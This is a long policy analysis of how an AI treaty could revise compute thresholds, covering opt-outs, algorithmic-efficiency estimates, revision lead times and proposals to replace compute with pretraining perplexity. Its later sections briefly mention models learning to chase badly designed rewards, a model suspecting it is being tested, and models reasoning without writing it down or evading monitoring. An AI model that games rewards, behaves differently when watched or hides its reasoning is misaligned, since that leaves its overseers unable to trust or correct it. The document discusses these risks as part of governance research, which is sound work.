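Advance authorisation, a limit on the size of revisions, an opt-out and a right to leave all protect a state from numbers it never approved, but they differ in how far they lead states to apply different thresholds.

| Safeguard | What a state accepts in advance | Cost in uniformity |
|---|---|---|
| Advance authorisation in national law | Its regulator must enact each new number | Thresholds differ until the slowest regulator finishes, and for longer if a legislature changes its mind |
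| Limit on the size of a revision | Any number within the limit | None within the limit; larger changes split the parties as ordinary amendments do |
| Opt-out | Any number it does not reject in time | A lasting gap each time a state rejects a number |
| Right to leave | Every number while it remains a party | One threshold for members and none for the state that leaves |

A state that leaves the treaty creates a bigger problem for the other parties than one that opts out of a new threshold. A state that opts out still reports its training runs and admits inspectors, while a state that leaves can stop doing both. Under the general law of treaties, a state remains responsible for violations from before it left, but that does little to address concerns about its next model. An opt-out can therefore be worth having even in a treaty that allows withdrawal, because it gives an angry government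 a less drastic option.

Advance authorisation preserves uniformity best. Drafters can remove most of the remaining differences between states by choosing a common starting date that gives every regulator time to finish, though everyone then waits longer. They should also avoid extra steps, at least for cuts to the threshold, such as the report to Congress that delayed changes to American limits on computer exports.

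The treaty could require each state, before it joins, to pass a law authorising later changes to the threshold. The other parties would then know from the start whether a vote to change the number would bind that state's developers. Some legislatures would refuse, so the treaty would have fewer members. But a state adds little by joining if its courts will not enforce a new number.

Drafters could also match the safeguard to the size of the change:

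1. The parties could move the threshold by up to a factor of three in a year, and the change would bind everyone.
2. For a change of up to a factor of ten, each state would have 90 days to opt out.
3. A larger change, or any change that took the threshold below 10^24 or above 10^28 FLOP, would need ratification.

Starting at 10^26, the parties would have to lower the number by a factor of about 2.5 a year to offset efficiency that doubles every nine months. The smallest category would be enough, and the threshold would reach 10^24 after about five years, when parliaments would have to review it. The arrangement depends on algorithms improving at roughly the expected pace. If efficiency instead grew 60-fold a year, the highest estimate that Barnett reports, the threshold would have to reach 10^24 in a little over a year, and the parties would need ratification again just when they had the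 least time for it.

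## Which way the number should move, and how fast

Governments can agree on a procedure for changing a compute threshold, accept the results as binding, and still want to move the threshold in opposite directions. A government that wants to keep reviewing models of a given ability has to lower it as algorithms improve, while one that wants to review only the largest developers has to raise it as they spend more. At recent rates, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would after two years fall to around 10^24 under the first aim or rise to around 2 × 10^26 under the second.

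How fast the threshold should move is also uncertain, especially if it should fall. Most published estimates put the improvement in algorithmic efficiency between about 2-fold and 60-fold a year. At the slow end, votes held as often as the Montreal Protocol's would keep up fairly well. At the fast end, only something like the EU's delegated acts would be quick enough.

### Lower for ability, higher for the largest developers

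The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024 with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Suppose the Commission had updated the number two years later, when its enforcement powers over model developers began. The right figure would have depended on what the threshold was for:

| Purpose | Assumed change per year | Threshold after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Keep covering models of the same ability | Efficiency triples | 1.1 × 10^24 |
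| Keep covering models of the same ability | Efficiency improves tenfold | 10^23 |
| Keep covering only the largest developers | Largest runs grow fourfold | 1.6 × 10^26 |
| Keep covering only the largest developers | Largest runs grow fivefold | 2.5 × 10^26 |

If efficiency triples every year, developers need a ninth as much compute for the same capability after two years, so a threshold of 10^25 would fall to about 1.1 × 10^24. If the threshold instead follows the largest training runs, and these grow fivefold a year, it would rise 25-fold in two years to 2.5 × 10^26, more than 200 times the first result.

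Heim and Koessler argue that the AI Act already implies the threshold should rise. The Act defines the abilities that make a model a systemic risk by comparison with the most advanced models, and lawmakers would have given a date if they had meant the most advanced models of 2024. France and Germany also wanted a higher threshold, though partly to help their own companies. But Heim and Koessler suspect that the Act lists more efficient hardware as a reason to amend the threshold because of a misunderstanding. Cheaper chips let more developers afford to train a model with 10^25 FLOP, but they don't change what that model can do. A regulator might raise the threshold to spare those developers the paperwork, but it would be accepting more risk.

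"Most advanced" can mean either the best models or the largest, and these are not always the same. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor, although GPT-5 did better on many tasks. OpenAI had put more of its effort into post-training, the stage in which a developer refines a model that has already learned from a large body of text. In the two and a half years after GPT-4's release in March 2023, most of the best models used less than three times as much compute as GPT-4. If the largest training runs had grown fivefold a year, they would have grown 56-fold in that time. A threshold that followed the best models would therefore have moved little. Epoch AI expected the gap between the best and the largest models to close, because post-training was growing so fast that it would soon take up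 much of the training budget.

Lowering the threshold brings in developers with much less money. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that AI chip performance per dollar has improved 49% a year since 2023. If algorithmic efficiency also triples every year and the threshold falls to match, a training run at the threshold becomes about 20 times cheaper in two years. A run that cost $40 million would cost $2 million, which many start-ups could afford. Heim and Koessler conclude that better algorithms can be a reason to raise a threshold as well as to lower it.

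Inspectors would also have to watch smaller sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calculates that a model that took 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips to train in 2022 would have taken only about 1,000 in 2024. Barnett adds that compute limits would probably stop working if someone could train a catastrophically dangerous model on a single consumer graphics chip. Problems would start long before that, because a threshold that began at 10^25 and fell threefold a year would reach 10^24 in about two years, and the small clusters that Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would leave unmonitored could carry out training runs of that size.

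### What better algorithms do to the risk

Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown argued in 2023 that more efficient training lets developers with less money reach existing abilities, while the richest developers use the same improvements to train models better than any before.

Suppose one developer can afford a training run of 10^26 FLOP and another a run of 10^25. After a year in which efficiency triples, the smaller developer can train a model that would have needed 3 × 10^25 FLOP the year before, and the larger one a model that would have needed 3 × 10^26. Abilities that nobody has seen before still appear first at the larger developer. If efficiency keeps tripling each year and neither budget changes, the smaller developer matches the larger one's original model after about two years.

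Governments can use that interval to learn from the largest models which abilities are dangerous, then decide whether to lower the threshold before other developers' models gain them. This is a good argument for having two thresholds. The parties could raise one in step with the largest runs and require full evaluations above it. They could lower the other as efficiency improves and require only a short report. They would have to revise two numbers instead of one, but would have less reason to argue about which way to move each one.

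Heim and Koessler also point out that efficiency gains set only an upper limit on how fast a threshold must fall. A regulator who cuts the threshold to a third each year keeps covering equally capable models, but those models may become less dangerous. Suppose a model trained with 10^26 FLOP can find security flaws in common software. Two years later, developers can train an equally good model with about 10^25 FLOP, but if companies have already used such models to repair their software, the new model is less useful to an attacker. The threshold could then fall more slowly, stay where it is or even rise.

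The limit is not strict, though. Heim and Koessler accept that malicious actors may become more numerous or more capable for reasons unrelated to AI. A previously tolerable model could then become dangerous, and the threshold might have to fall faster than efficiency improved. Regulators are likely to know less about these changes than about compute, so efficiency is a reasonable starting point for a cut, provided that somebody checks whether the risk has changed in step with efficiency.

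The right threshold also depends on what regulators learn. They impose duties on the largest models mostly because they are unsure what those models can do. If reviews find that models just above the threshold are harmless, regulators have grounds to raise it, regardless of changes in efficiency.

### How researchers measure efficiency

Developers rarely retrain the same model with better methods, so researchers can't observe efficiency gains directly and instead estimate them in three main ways.

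The simplest way to estimate how fast compute requirements are falling is to pick a level of performance, plot how much compute each model that reaches it took against its release date, and fit a line. If a model from 2023 needed 2 × 10^25 FLOP and an equally good one from 2025 needed 2 × 10^24, the requirement fell tenfold in two years, or about 3.2-fold a year.

Few models have both a known training compute and a comparable test score, so a single pair can distort the result. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 essay by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, gives an extreme example. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. If that monthly rate held for a year, compute efficiency would improve by a factor of 5^12, or more than 200 million.

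*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* fits a statistical model to many AI models at once. It assumes that a model's ability is k × log(compute) + b, where k measures how much additional compute helps and b measures the quality of the methods. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed to reach the same ability falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k). The study estimated k at 0.168 from three families of Llama models, each of which Meta released in several sizes trained in the same way. It found that b rose by 0.297 a year among the leading models. These estimates imply that the compute needed for the same ability fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

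Because k is in an exponent, small errors in it have large effects. Using k from only the Llama 2 family gives about 4x per year, while using k from Llama 3.1 gives about 20x. The study could not explain why the Llama 3.1 models gave a different figure.

Experiments avoid some of these problems because researchers control what changes. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small language models with and without particular improvements and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same error. Most improvements saved less than half of the compute. Together, they produced a 7.9-fold gain over an older design, compared with the 21.7-fold gain predicted by multiplying their separate gains.

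### From two to sixty times a year

The best-known estimate is Ho and colleagues' from 2024, which used hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, so that over the whole period it fell about 22,000-fold. Later researchers have reached figures both well below and far above that rate:

| Source | Basis | Yearly gain | Halving time |
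|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Language models, 2012–2023 | About 3 times (1.5 to 64) | 8 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Experiments, extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | 2.1 times | 11 months |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Leading models on a common scale | 6 times (1 to 50) | 5 months |
| Epoch AI | Ho's best guess in February 2026 | 10 times (2 to 50) | 4 months |

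*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, the institute where Scher works, has the highest figures and is the source of the 60 at the top of Barnett's range. MIRI drew lines through the models from 2023 to 2025 that had reached each level of ability with the least compute. A weighted average of the slopes gives about 60 times a year, which means the compute needed halves every two months. The median slope gives 16 times, so the choice of average changes the answer almost fourfold. MIRI expected about 20 times for the following year, with a range of 2 to 200.

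Other recent estimates are lower. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses the length of tasks that models can complete to estimate a rate of about 3.5 times a year, including post-training. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pools four earlier estimates and gets about 2.5 times a year, with a range of roughly 1.5 to 7.5. However, that pooled figure relies mainly on the compute needed to run a finished model, and a threshold on training compute should be based on the compute needed to train one.

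Diplomats will most likely start with the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review that many governments support. It cites a 2024 estimate of roughly 2 to 6 times a year.

Researchers differ partly because they count different improvements. Ho and colleagues left out post-training, which has since become one of the main ways to improve a model. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, holds training data and model size fixed and estimates progress of only about 1.6 times a year. Ho now thinks better data may account for most of the gains, including data that larger models generate. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on a larger one's outputs. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with about 3% of its training compute. An estimate that includes such models will show much faster progress, but they need less compute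 only because someone has already trained the larger model.

Estimates of algorithmic progress also depend on the size of the training run. In Gundlach and colleagues' small-scale experiments, all the improvements they could account for gave a combined gain of less than 100 times, compared with Ho's 22,000. They attribute most of the gap to the switch from LSTMs, the usual design for language models until about 2017, to Transformers, the design behind today's models. The advantage of Transformers grows with compute, from about 6 times at 10^15 FLOP to 26 times at 3 × 10^16, by the figures in Ho's essay. Extrapolating to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the trend value for notable models in 2023, gives a total gain of about 3,360 times. Epoch AI estimates that the largest runs that year were more than 1,000 times bigger.

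A treaty with several thresholds would therefore need a separate rate for each. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP might have to fall faster than one of 10^22. But Gundlach and colleagues' experiments stopped at around 10^18 FLOP, so nobody knows how large the difference is at the sizes that matter to regulators.

Measured progress also depends on the starting point. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts models, in which only part of the network works on each input. These models become about 63% more efficient every year compared with LSTMs, but they remain about twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers, so there is no yearly gain over that baseline. Treaty parties should therefore measure progress from the best methods in use when they agreed the threshold. An estimate that starts from the methods of 2012 may include improvements that the original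 threshold already took into account.

None of these estimates measures exactly what a regulator needs, which is the fall in total training compute, including post-training, for large models and compared with recent methods. MIRI's estimate comes closest, but its trend lines rest on few models and are subject to all the uncertainty about how much compute companies used. Gundlach and colleagues have the most careful method, but they leave out post-training and rely on a long extrapolation. For a first threshold, assuming a fall of 3 to 10 times a year seems sensible. Assuming a twofold annual fall would probably leave the threshold too high, while assuming a 60-fold fall would cut it by a factor of 3,600 in two years on weak evidence.

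### How fast the largest runs grow

Estimates of compute growth in the largest training runs agree much better, because researchers only have to add up operations, not judge performance. In 2024, Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* recommended an estimate of four to five times a year. The group's November 2026 update gives five times a year for leading language models since 2020, or a doubling every 5.2 months. An earlier summary gives a 90% range of four to six times a year.

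The known training runs of the last two years imply a lower threshold than the trend does. When the AI Act came into force in 2024, the largest run in Epoch AI's list of big models was Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, at about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. The EU's threshold of 10^25 was a fifth of that. By mid-2026 the largest known run was Grok 4, from July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26, and a fifth of that is 10^26. The trend implies 1.6 to 2.5 × 10^26. The known runs may fall short of it because developers were concentrating on post-training, or because they no longer publish enough for anyone to identify the largest run.

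Based on public evidence, a threshold meant to follow the largest developers should have risen about tenfold by now. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports that Erben and colleagues recommended the same increase for the EU, from 10^25 to 10^26, along with periodic reviews.

### Lead times against the halving time

The longer a procedure takes to lower the threshold, the more outdated the new number will be when it takes effect. If the parties choose a number that fits today's methods, it will be too high by a factor of 2^(L/h) on the day it takes effect, where L is the number of months between the choice and that day, and h is the number of months in which the compute needed for a given performance halves.

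An adjustment to the ozone treaty takes at least 14 months from proposal to legal effect. With h at eight months, 2^(14/8) is about 3.4. If governments proposed a threshold of 10^25 FLOP today, developers could reach the same ability with about 3 × 10^24 by the time it applied. The table repeats the calculation for other procedures and for a slower and a faster rate of progress:

| Procedure | Lead time | Gain of 2.1 times a year | Halving every 8 months | Gain of 10 times a year |
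|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU delegated act, without objection or extension | 3 months | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Ozone adjustment, from proposal | 14 months | 2.4 | 3.4 | 15 |
| US computer export limit agreed in 2009 | 18 months | 3.0 | 4.8 | 32 |
| FATF's 2025 payment rules | 66 months | 59 | About 300 | About 300,000 |

The comparison favors the export limit and the FATF rules because their lead times start when governments agreed, while the ozone figure includes the six months for which a proposal must circulate. Even so, lead times of up to 18 months look tolerable at the middle rate, because existing thresholds already differ widely. At a rate of tenfold a year, even the ozone timetable is too slow.

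If the halving time in the formula dropped from eight months to four, the factor for the ozone timetable would be squared, from 3.4 to about 11. That could happen if AI systems took over more AI research. In Tadepalli's model, which assumes no growth in chips or human staff, a self-sustaining acceleration of this kind occurred in 49% of simulations. Tadepalli warns against reading that figure as a probability, and found that better data on efficiency would reduce the uncertainty more than better data on everything else in the model combined.

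### What the comparison leaves out

Governments can set a threshold in advance for the day it takes effect, much as the parties to the ozone treaty agreed in 1990 on a phase-out for 2000. With a 14-month lead time and an eight-month halving time, they would divide the current threshold by 3.4. The delay would then cause an error only if they misjudged the rate of efficiency improvement. If efficiency improved 2.1 times a year, the new threshold would be about 1.4 times too low, and if it improved tenfold, about 4.4 times too high. Neither error is disastrous. But planning ahead can't make up for a delay as long as FATF's 66 months, after which the threshold could be about 1,000 times too high if efficiency improved tenfold a year.

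A safety margin can also allow for delays in revising the threshold, and it doesn't require a forecast. Heim and Koessler suggest that regulators could set a threshold about ten times lower than they otherwise would, because developers keep finding ways to improve models after initial training. At a halving time of eight months, a tenfold margin would last about 27 months if regulators used all of it for the delay. The lower threshold would include many harmless models at first.

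A threshold below the size of the largest runs already contains a margin of this sort. Suppose a dangerous ability first appears in a model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about the size of Grok 4. The table gives the time before developers could reproduce it below a fixed threshold:

| Threshold | Efficiency triples every year | Efficiency improves tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 43 months | 20 months |
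| 10^26 FLOP | 18 months | 8 months |

If governments noticed the ability at once and proposed a lower threshold, the 14-month ozone procedure would finish in time in three of these four cases, but not for a threshold of 10^26 with fast progress. Treaty parties with a slow procedure therefore have a reason to start with a lower threshold. This calculation assumes that the ability appears first in one of the largest models and that somebody tests for it.

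The formula also uses an average rate, although progress can be uneven. Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the gains they measured to one change, the move to Transformers, which made training about 77 times more efficient at 2017 budgets. If a comparable change came during a 14-month wait, a threshold based on the average rate would be far too high when it took effect. In the long periods between such changes, the threshold would fall faster than necessary. Parties that revise the threshold in advance would therefore also want an emergency procedure.

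The treaty itself could change how fast the threshold goes out of date. If the largest algorithmic gains come only with large amounts of compute, as Gundlach and colleagues suggest, then limits on compute would slow algorithmic progress. A ban on training above the threshold might therefore keep it current for longer. A duty to notify a regulator and undergo a review would have little such effect, since developers could keep increasing the size of their training runs.

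The lead times in the comparison also reflect the needs of other industries, such as banks that have to rebuild payment systems for FATF. An AI developer that crossed a lower threshold would have to file a report and test its model, which takes weeks or months, so a treaty would not need to copy the longer delays. Under a ban, developers would need enough notice to finish or redesign runs already under way.

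If a threshold is meant to rise with the largest training runs, delay leaves it too low. At fivefold growth a year, it would need to be about 6.5 times higher after 14 months and 11 times higher after 18. Regulators would then review more ordinary models than they intended, which would mean more work for them and for smaller developers. They could reduce that work by exempting models that a first check shows to be ordinary, without waiting for the treaty to change. They have no similar remedy when a threshold is too high, because they may never hear about the models below it.

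## Whether compute is still the right thing to count

Revising a compute threshold helps only if training compute still indicates what a model can do. On 4 December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took far less. They include models that advanced the state of the art, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an account in the Chinese technology press. The laws in California, New York and Illinois all set their thresholds at 10^26 FLOP, so a developer that trained only such models would have no obligations under them.

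Compute is still useful for choosing which models to examine, because officials can know it before training begins. But it is a poor test on its own, and perplexity, the shared measure OpenAI proposed in November, misses more than compute does. Treaty drafters therefore need a way to add a second measure without negotiating a new treaty.

### Hooker's objection

*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) called the thresholds of the time shortsighted, a month before the EU's came into force. Hooker argued that the relationship between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing", and that people overestimate how well they can predict which abilities will appear at which scale. No model then in use met the 10^26 threshold in President Biden's executive order. In her view, officials were acting on a belief that larger models would bring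 new dangers, rather than auditing the harms of existing ones.

Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a guide for policymakers based on the essay, suggests improving compute thresholds by having them move over time and setting clearer rules for counting FLOP. It also suggests other ways of choosing which models to scrutinise, which could replace compute thresholds.

In 2024 this was mostly a warning about the future. Since then, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, has published the company's own figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He thinks a developer might now stay at the frontier without any training run above 10^26 FLOP, because algorithms have improved so quickly.

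The disclosure covers most, but not all, of this year's Claude models. Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) that the strongest ones, Mythos and Fable, may have used more compute. If so, compute still separates the best models from the rest, but the models just behind them are below the American threshold.

### Getting more ability without a bigger training run

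Better algorithms make a compute threshold outdated, and governments can correct for that by lowering it. Distillation, fine-tuning and extra compute at the time of use are harder to correct for, because they let a developer make a model more capable in ways the compute count doesn't reflect.

Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* describes how a developer could use distillation to stay below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The developer could train a small "student" model on the answers of a large "teacher", making it nearly as capable while using less compute than the threshold. The EU counts compute used to generate synthetic data, but generating the teacher's answers usually takes far less compute than training the teacher. The student's developer could also be a different company in a different country. But distillation has limits. *Scale or Reason?*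 (2025) found that teaching small models to reason step by step helped only from about 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Smaller models often followed dead ends or restated the problem.

A developer can fine-tune a model that somebody else trained. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements like this can be worth a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. Suppose a company downloads a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP and spends another 10^24 on improving it. The result could match an unimproved model trained with 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP or more, although the company's own run was far below every threshold in force. Drafters could close most of this gap by also counting the compute used to train the original model.

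Extra compute at the time of use is the hardest to capture. Suppose a model finds a working attack on a piece of software in 20% of its attempts. Anyone who runs it 20 times and tests each result has about a 99% chance of finding one, because the chance that all 20 fail is 0.8^20, or about 1%. The training compute is the same whether the model is run once or 20 times. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives the example of an ability that would need 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers once, but perhaps only 10^24 in one that samples many answers or reasons for longer.

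Regulators could monitor how people use models instead of counting compute. Ansari assessed twenty ways of monitoring or limiting use and found that fifteen rely on technology already in commercial service. But none was adequate against a well-resourced state running its own models, which is the case a treaty between rival powers must address.

### Why a weak link may be enough

In reply to Hooker, Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude proxy for risk, but think the criticism overlooks that a threshold only selects models for review. Better proxies either come too late for this first step (capability tests and user numbers) or are much harder to measure ("effective compute", which adjusts raw compute for better algorithms).

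This answer doesn't help with dangerous models below the threshold, which get no review. A filter can therefore work despite a weak link between compute and risk only if the threshold is low enough. McCandlish's disclosure makes that condition harder to meet. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic has called since June 2026 for lowering the threshold for large developers to 10^25 FLOP. If the EU had raised its threshold to 10^26, as Erben and colleagues recommended, most of this year's Claude models would be below it.

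### What perplexity measures

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that instead of using compute, developers compare models by how well they predict text after pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training.

If a model predicts a three-word text one word at a time and gives the correct words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/64. Perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4, so on average the model's predictions were as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely words. A better model that gave each correct word a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2. Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which is about 1.39 for the first model and 0.69 for the second. Lower is better on both scales.

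Pachocki asked developers to agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and to cross each one only once they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Perplexity sums up broad ability in one number, and it doesn't reach a ceiling as quickly as most tests do. A developer can also measure it before reinforcement learning, which may carry its own risks.

On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, backed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and that a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The reasons for revising these limits would differ from those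 for revising existing thresholds. Better monitoring would be a reason to move a limit, but better algorithms or larger budgets would not. The proposal doesn't specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules.

### Anthropic's reply

Kaplan welcomed OpenAI's figures and published Anthropic's, but argued that pretraining loss would make a bad limit. His main evidence is that models with the same loss can differ greatly in ability, because loss leaves out reinforcement learning. The table shows OpenAI's published losses alongside the scores that Anthropic calculated with its own version of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, as 机器之心 gives them:

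| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

A limit set at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was much more capable. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) also credits reinforcement learning with much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3. A compute threshold would at least cover that training if the counting rule included it.

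Kaplan also objects that developers could make their loss look worse with almost no downside, for example by changing how they wind down pretraining, because customers don't buy a model for its loss. Making a capability score look worse would mean selling a worse product or lying. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that could never produce the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. Auditors would catch that trick by reading the training code, but subtler versions might be hard to tell from legitimate design choices.

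Perplexity can also mislead when nobody is cheating. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that the more accurate model doesn't always have the better perplexity. Suppose one model gives the right word a probability of 99% three times and 0.1% once. Its perplexity is about 5.7. Another model gives the right word a probability of 40% every time but always ranks a wrong word slightly higher. Its perplexity is 2.5, a much better (lower) score, although its first choice is never right.

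Kaplan also expects a limit on pretraining to push developers towards heavier reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach models to chase scores. In Anthropic's automated tests of four recent models, the score for misaligned behaviour fell as pretraining got stronger, from 3.19 for the smallest model to 2.67 for the largest. This is weak evidence, as Kaplan concedes, because the largest model was also the most likely to suspect that it was being tested. OpenAI worries instead that stronger pretraining lets models do more reasoning without writing it down, which makes them harder to monitor.

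The two companies disagree less than they appear to in the exchange. Pachocki had already listed advances outside pretraining among the proposal's weaknesses. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning, alongside capability scores, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and figures on how much AI research AI systems do. Larsen and colleagues think a perplexity limit would be useful even in its current form if a reasonable third party applied it, but less useful than other ways of slowing development.

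A perplexity limit would also need revising at an irregular pace. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, find that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. A limit set 0.05 below the best model would have lasted more than two years at the old rate but would last less than four months at the new one, which is barely enough time to revise it even by an EU delegated act.

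### What a treaty would need to change its unit

To use perplexity, governments would first have to agree on a test text and a way of scoring it. OpenAI tested on code from its own codebase, and Anthropic tested on different data. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's warning that readers can compare the shapes of the two companies' curves but not their heights.

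Each developer also chooses how its models divide text into pieces called tokens. Suppose two models each give a sentence a total probability of 1/64, but one splits it into three tokens and the other into two. Their perplexities are 4 and 8, although they predicted the sentence equally well. Scoring per character would solve this. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily produce a shared test set, but China and the United States might argue about how much of it should be in Chinese. Inspectors would also need the developer to run the raw model on a secret text, which is much more intrusive than checking a cloud provider's records of chip use.

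If the treaty changed its unit, governments would have to compare the old unit with the new one. That was hard for Congress when the United States replaced MTOPS and loosened its export limit at the same time. Developers could report both measures for every large model for a year before the change, so that the treaty's technical staff could publish how many models the threshold would cover under each.

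The comparison would also help decide whether a change counts as an adjustment or an amendment. Some changes are conversions, such as correcting for the number format a chip uses. Chips can perform more operations per second with 8-bit numbers than with 16-bit ones (about 4.4 times as many on Nvidia's Rubin chips, by Nesov's figures), so a treaty that counted raw operations might record several times as much compute for the same hours on the same chips. The parties could correct for this by adjustment, as parties to the Montreal Protocol do with ozone conversion factors, because the rule's effect would stay roughly the same.

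Loss cannot be converted into capability. In Anthropic's comparison, GPT-4.5 ranks first on loss and third on capability, so a limit on loss and a limit on capability would not always cover the same models. Models can also rank differently on compute and capability. Replacing one measure with another therefore changes which developers owe duties, and governments that agreed to one rule could fairly say they had not agreed to the other. Dropping compute altogether should require an amendment.

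Adding a second measure could be easier than replacing compute. If a model is covered when it passes either limit, the addition can only widen coverage, but if the model must pass both, as with the revenue test in the American states, the addition can only narrow it. A treaty could let a large majority make additions that widen coverage but require ratification for those that narrow it, since a majority could otherwise use an extra condition to exempt its own developers.

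The technical staff could have a narrower power to require reports under a new measure without attaching any other duties to it. They would then have data before any vote, and governments would have given up only some information. The treaty's main text could define its subject by ability, such as "the most capable general-purpose models", and leave the measures to an annex that the parties can change more easily.

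### The EU's power to go below the line

The EU AI Act already works largely this way. The duties apply to models with "high-impact capabilities", and passing 10^25 FLOP creates only a presumption that a model has them. As Fenwick notes, Article 51(1)(a) also allows other evidence, including benchmarks. The Commission can also decide that a particular model has equivalent capabilities or impact, using criteria in an annex that include the model's size, test results and number of business users. Article 51(3) lets the Commission add benchmarks and indicators by the same delegated acts that change the compute threshold, so adding a new measure is legally no harder than changing the threshold.

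The Commission could designate a distilled model that took 5 × 10^24 FLOP without lowering the threshold for everyone, but it would have to find the model first. A developer below the threshold may not consider its model high-impact, and so may not notify anyone, and a company can use a model internally for months before outsiders know what it can do. Each designation also takes staff time, and the developer can dispute it.

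An international body would find the power to designate individual models harder to use, because naming a model means naming a company and, in effect, its government. If the United States and China each had a veto, each would probably block the designation of its leading developer's model. A weaker version might be accepted, in which any party could ask the host government to review a model below the threshold and the host would have to reply in writing within a month. Each review that found a dangerous model would also be evidence about where the threshold should be. If several such models turned up at around 2 × 10^25 FLOP, a government that wanted to keep a threshold of 10^26 would have to explain why.
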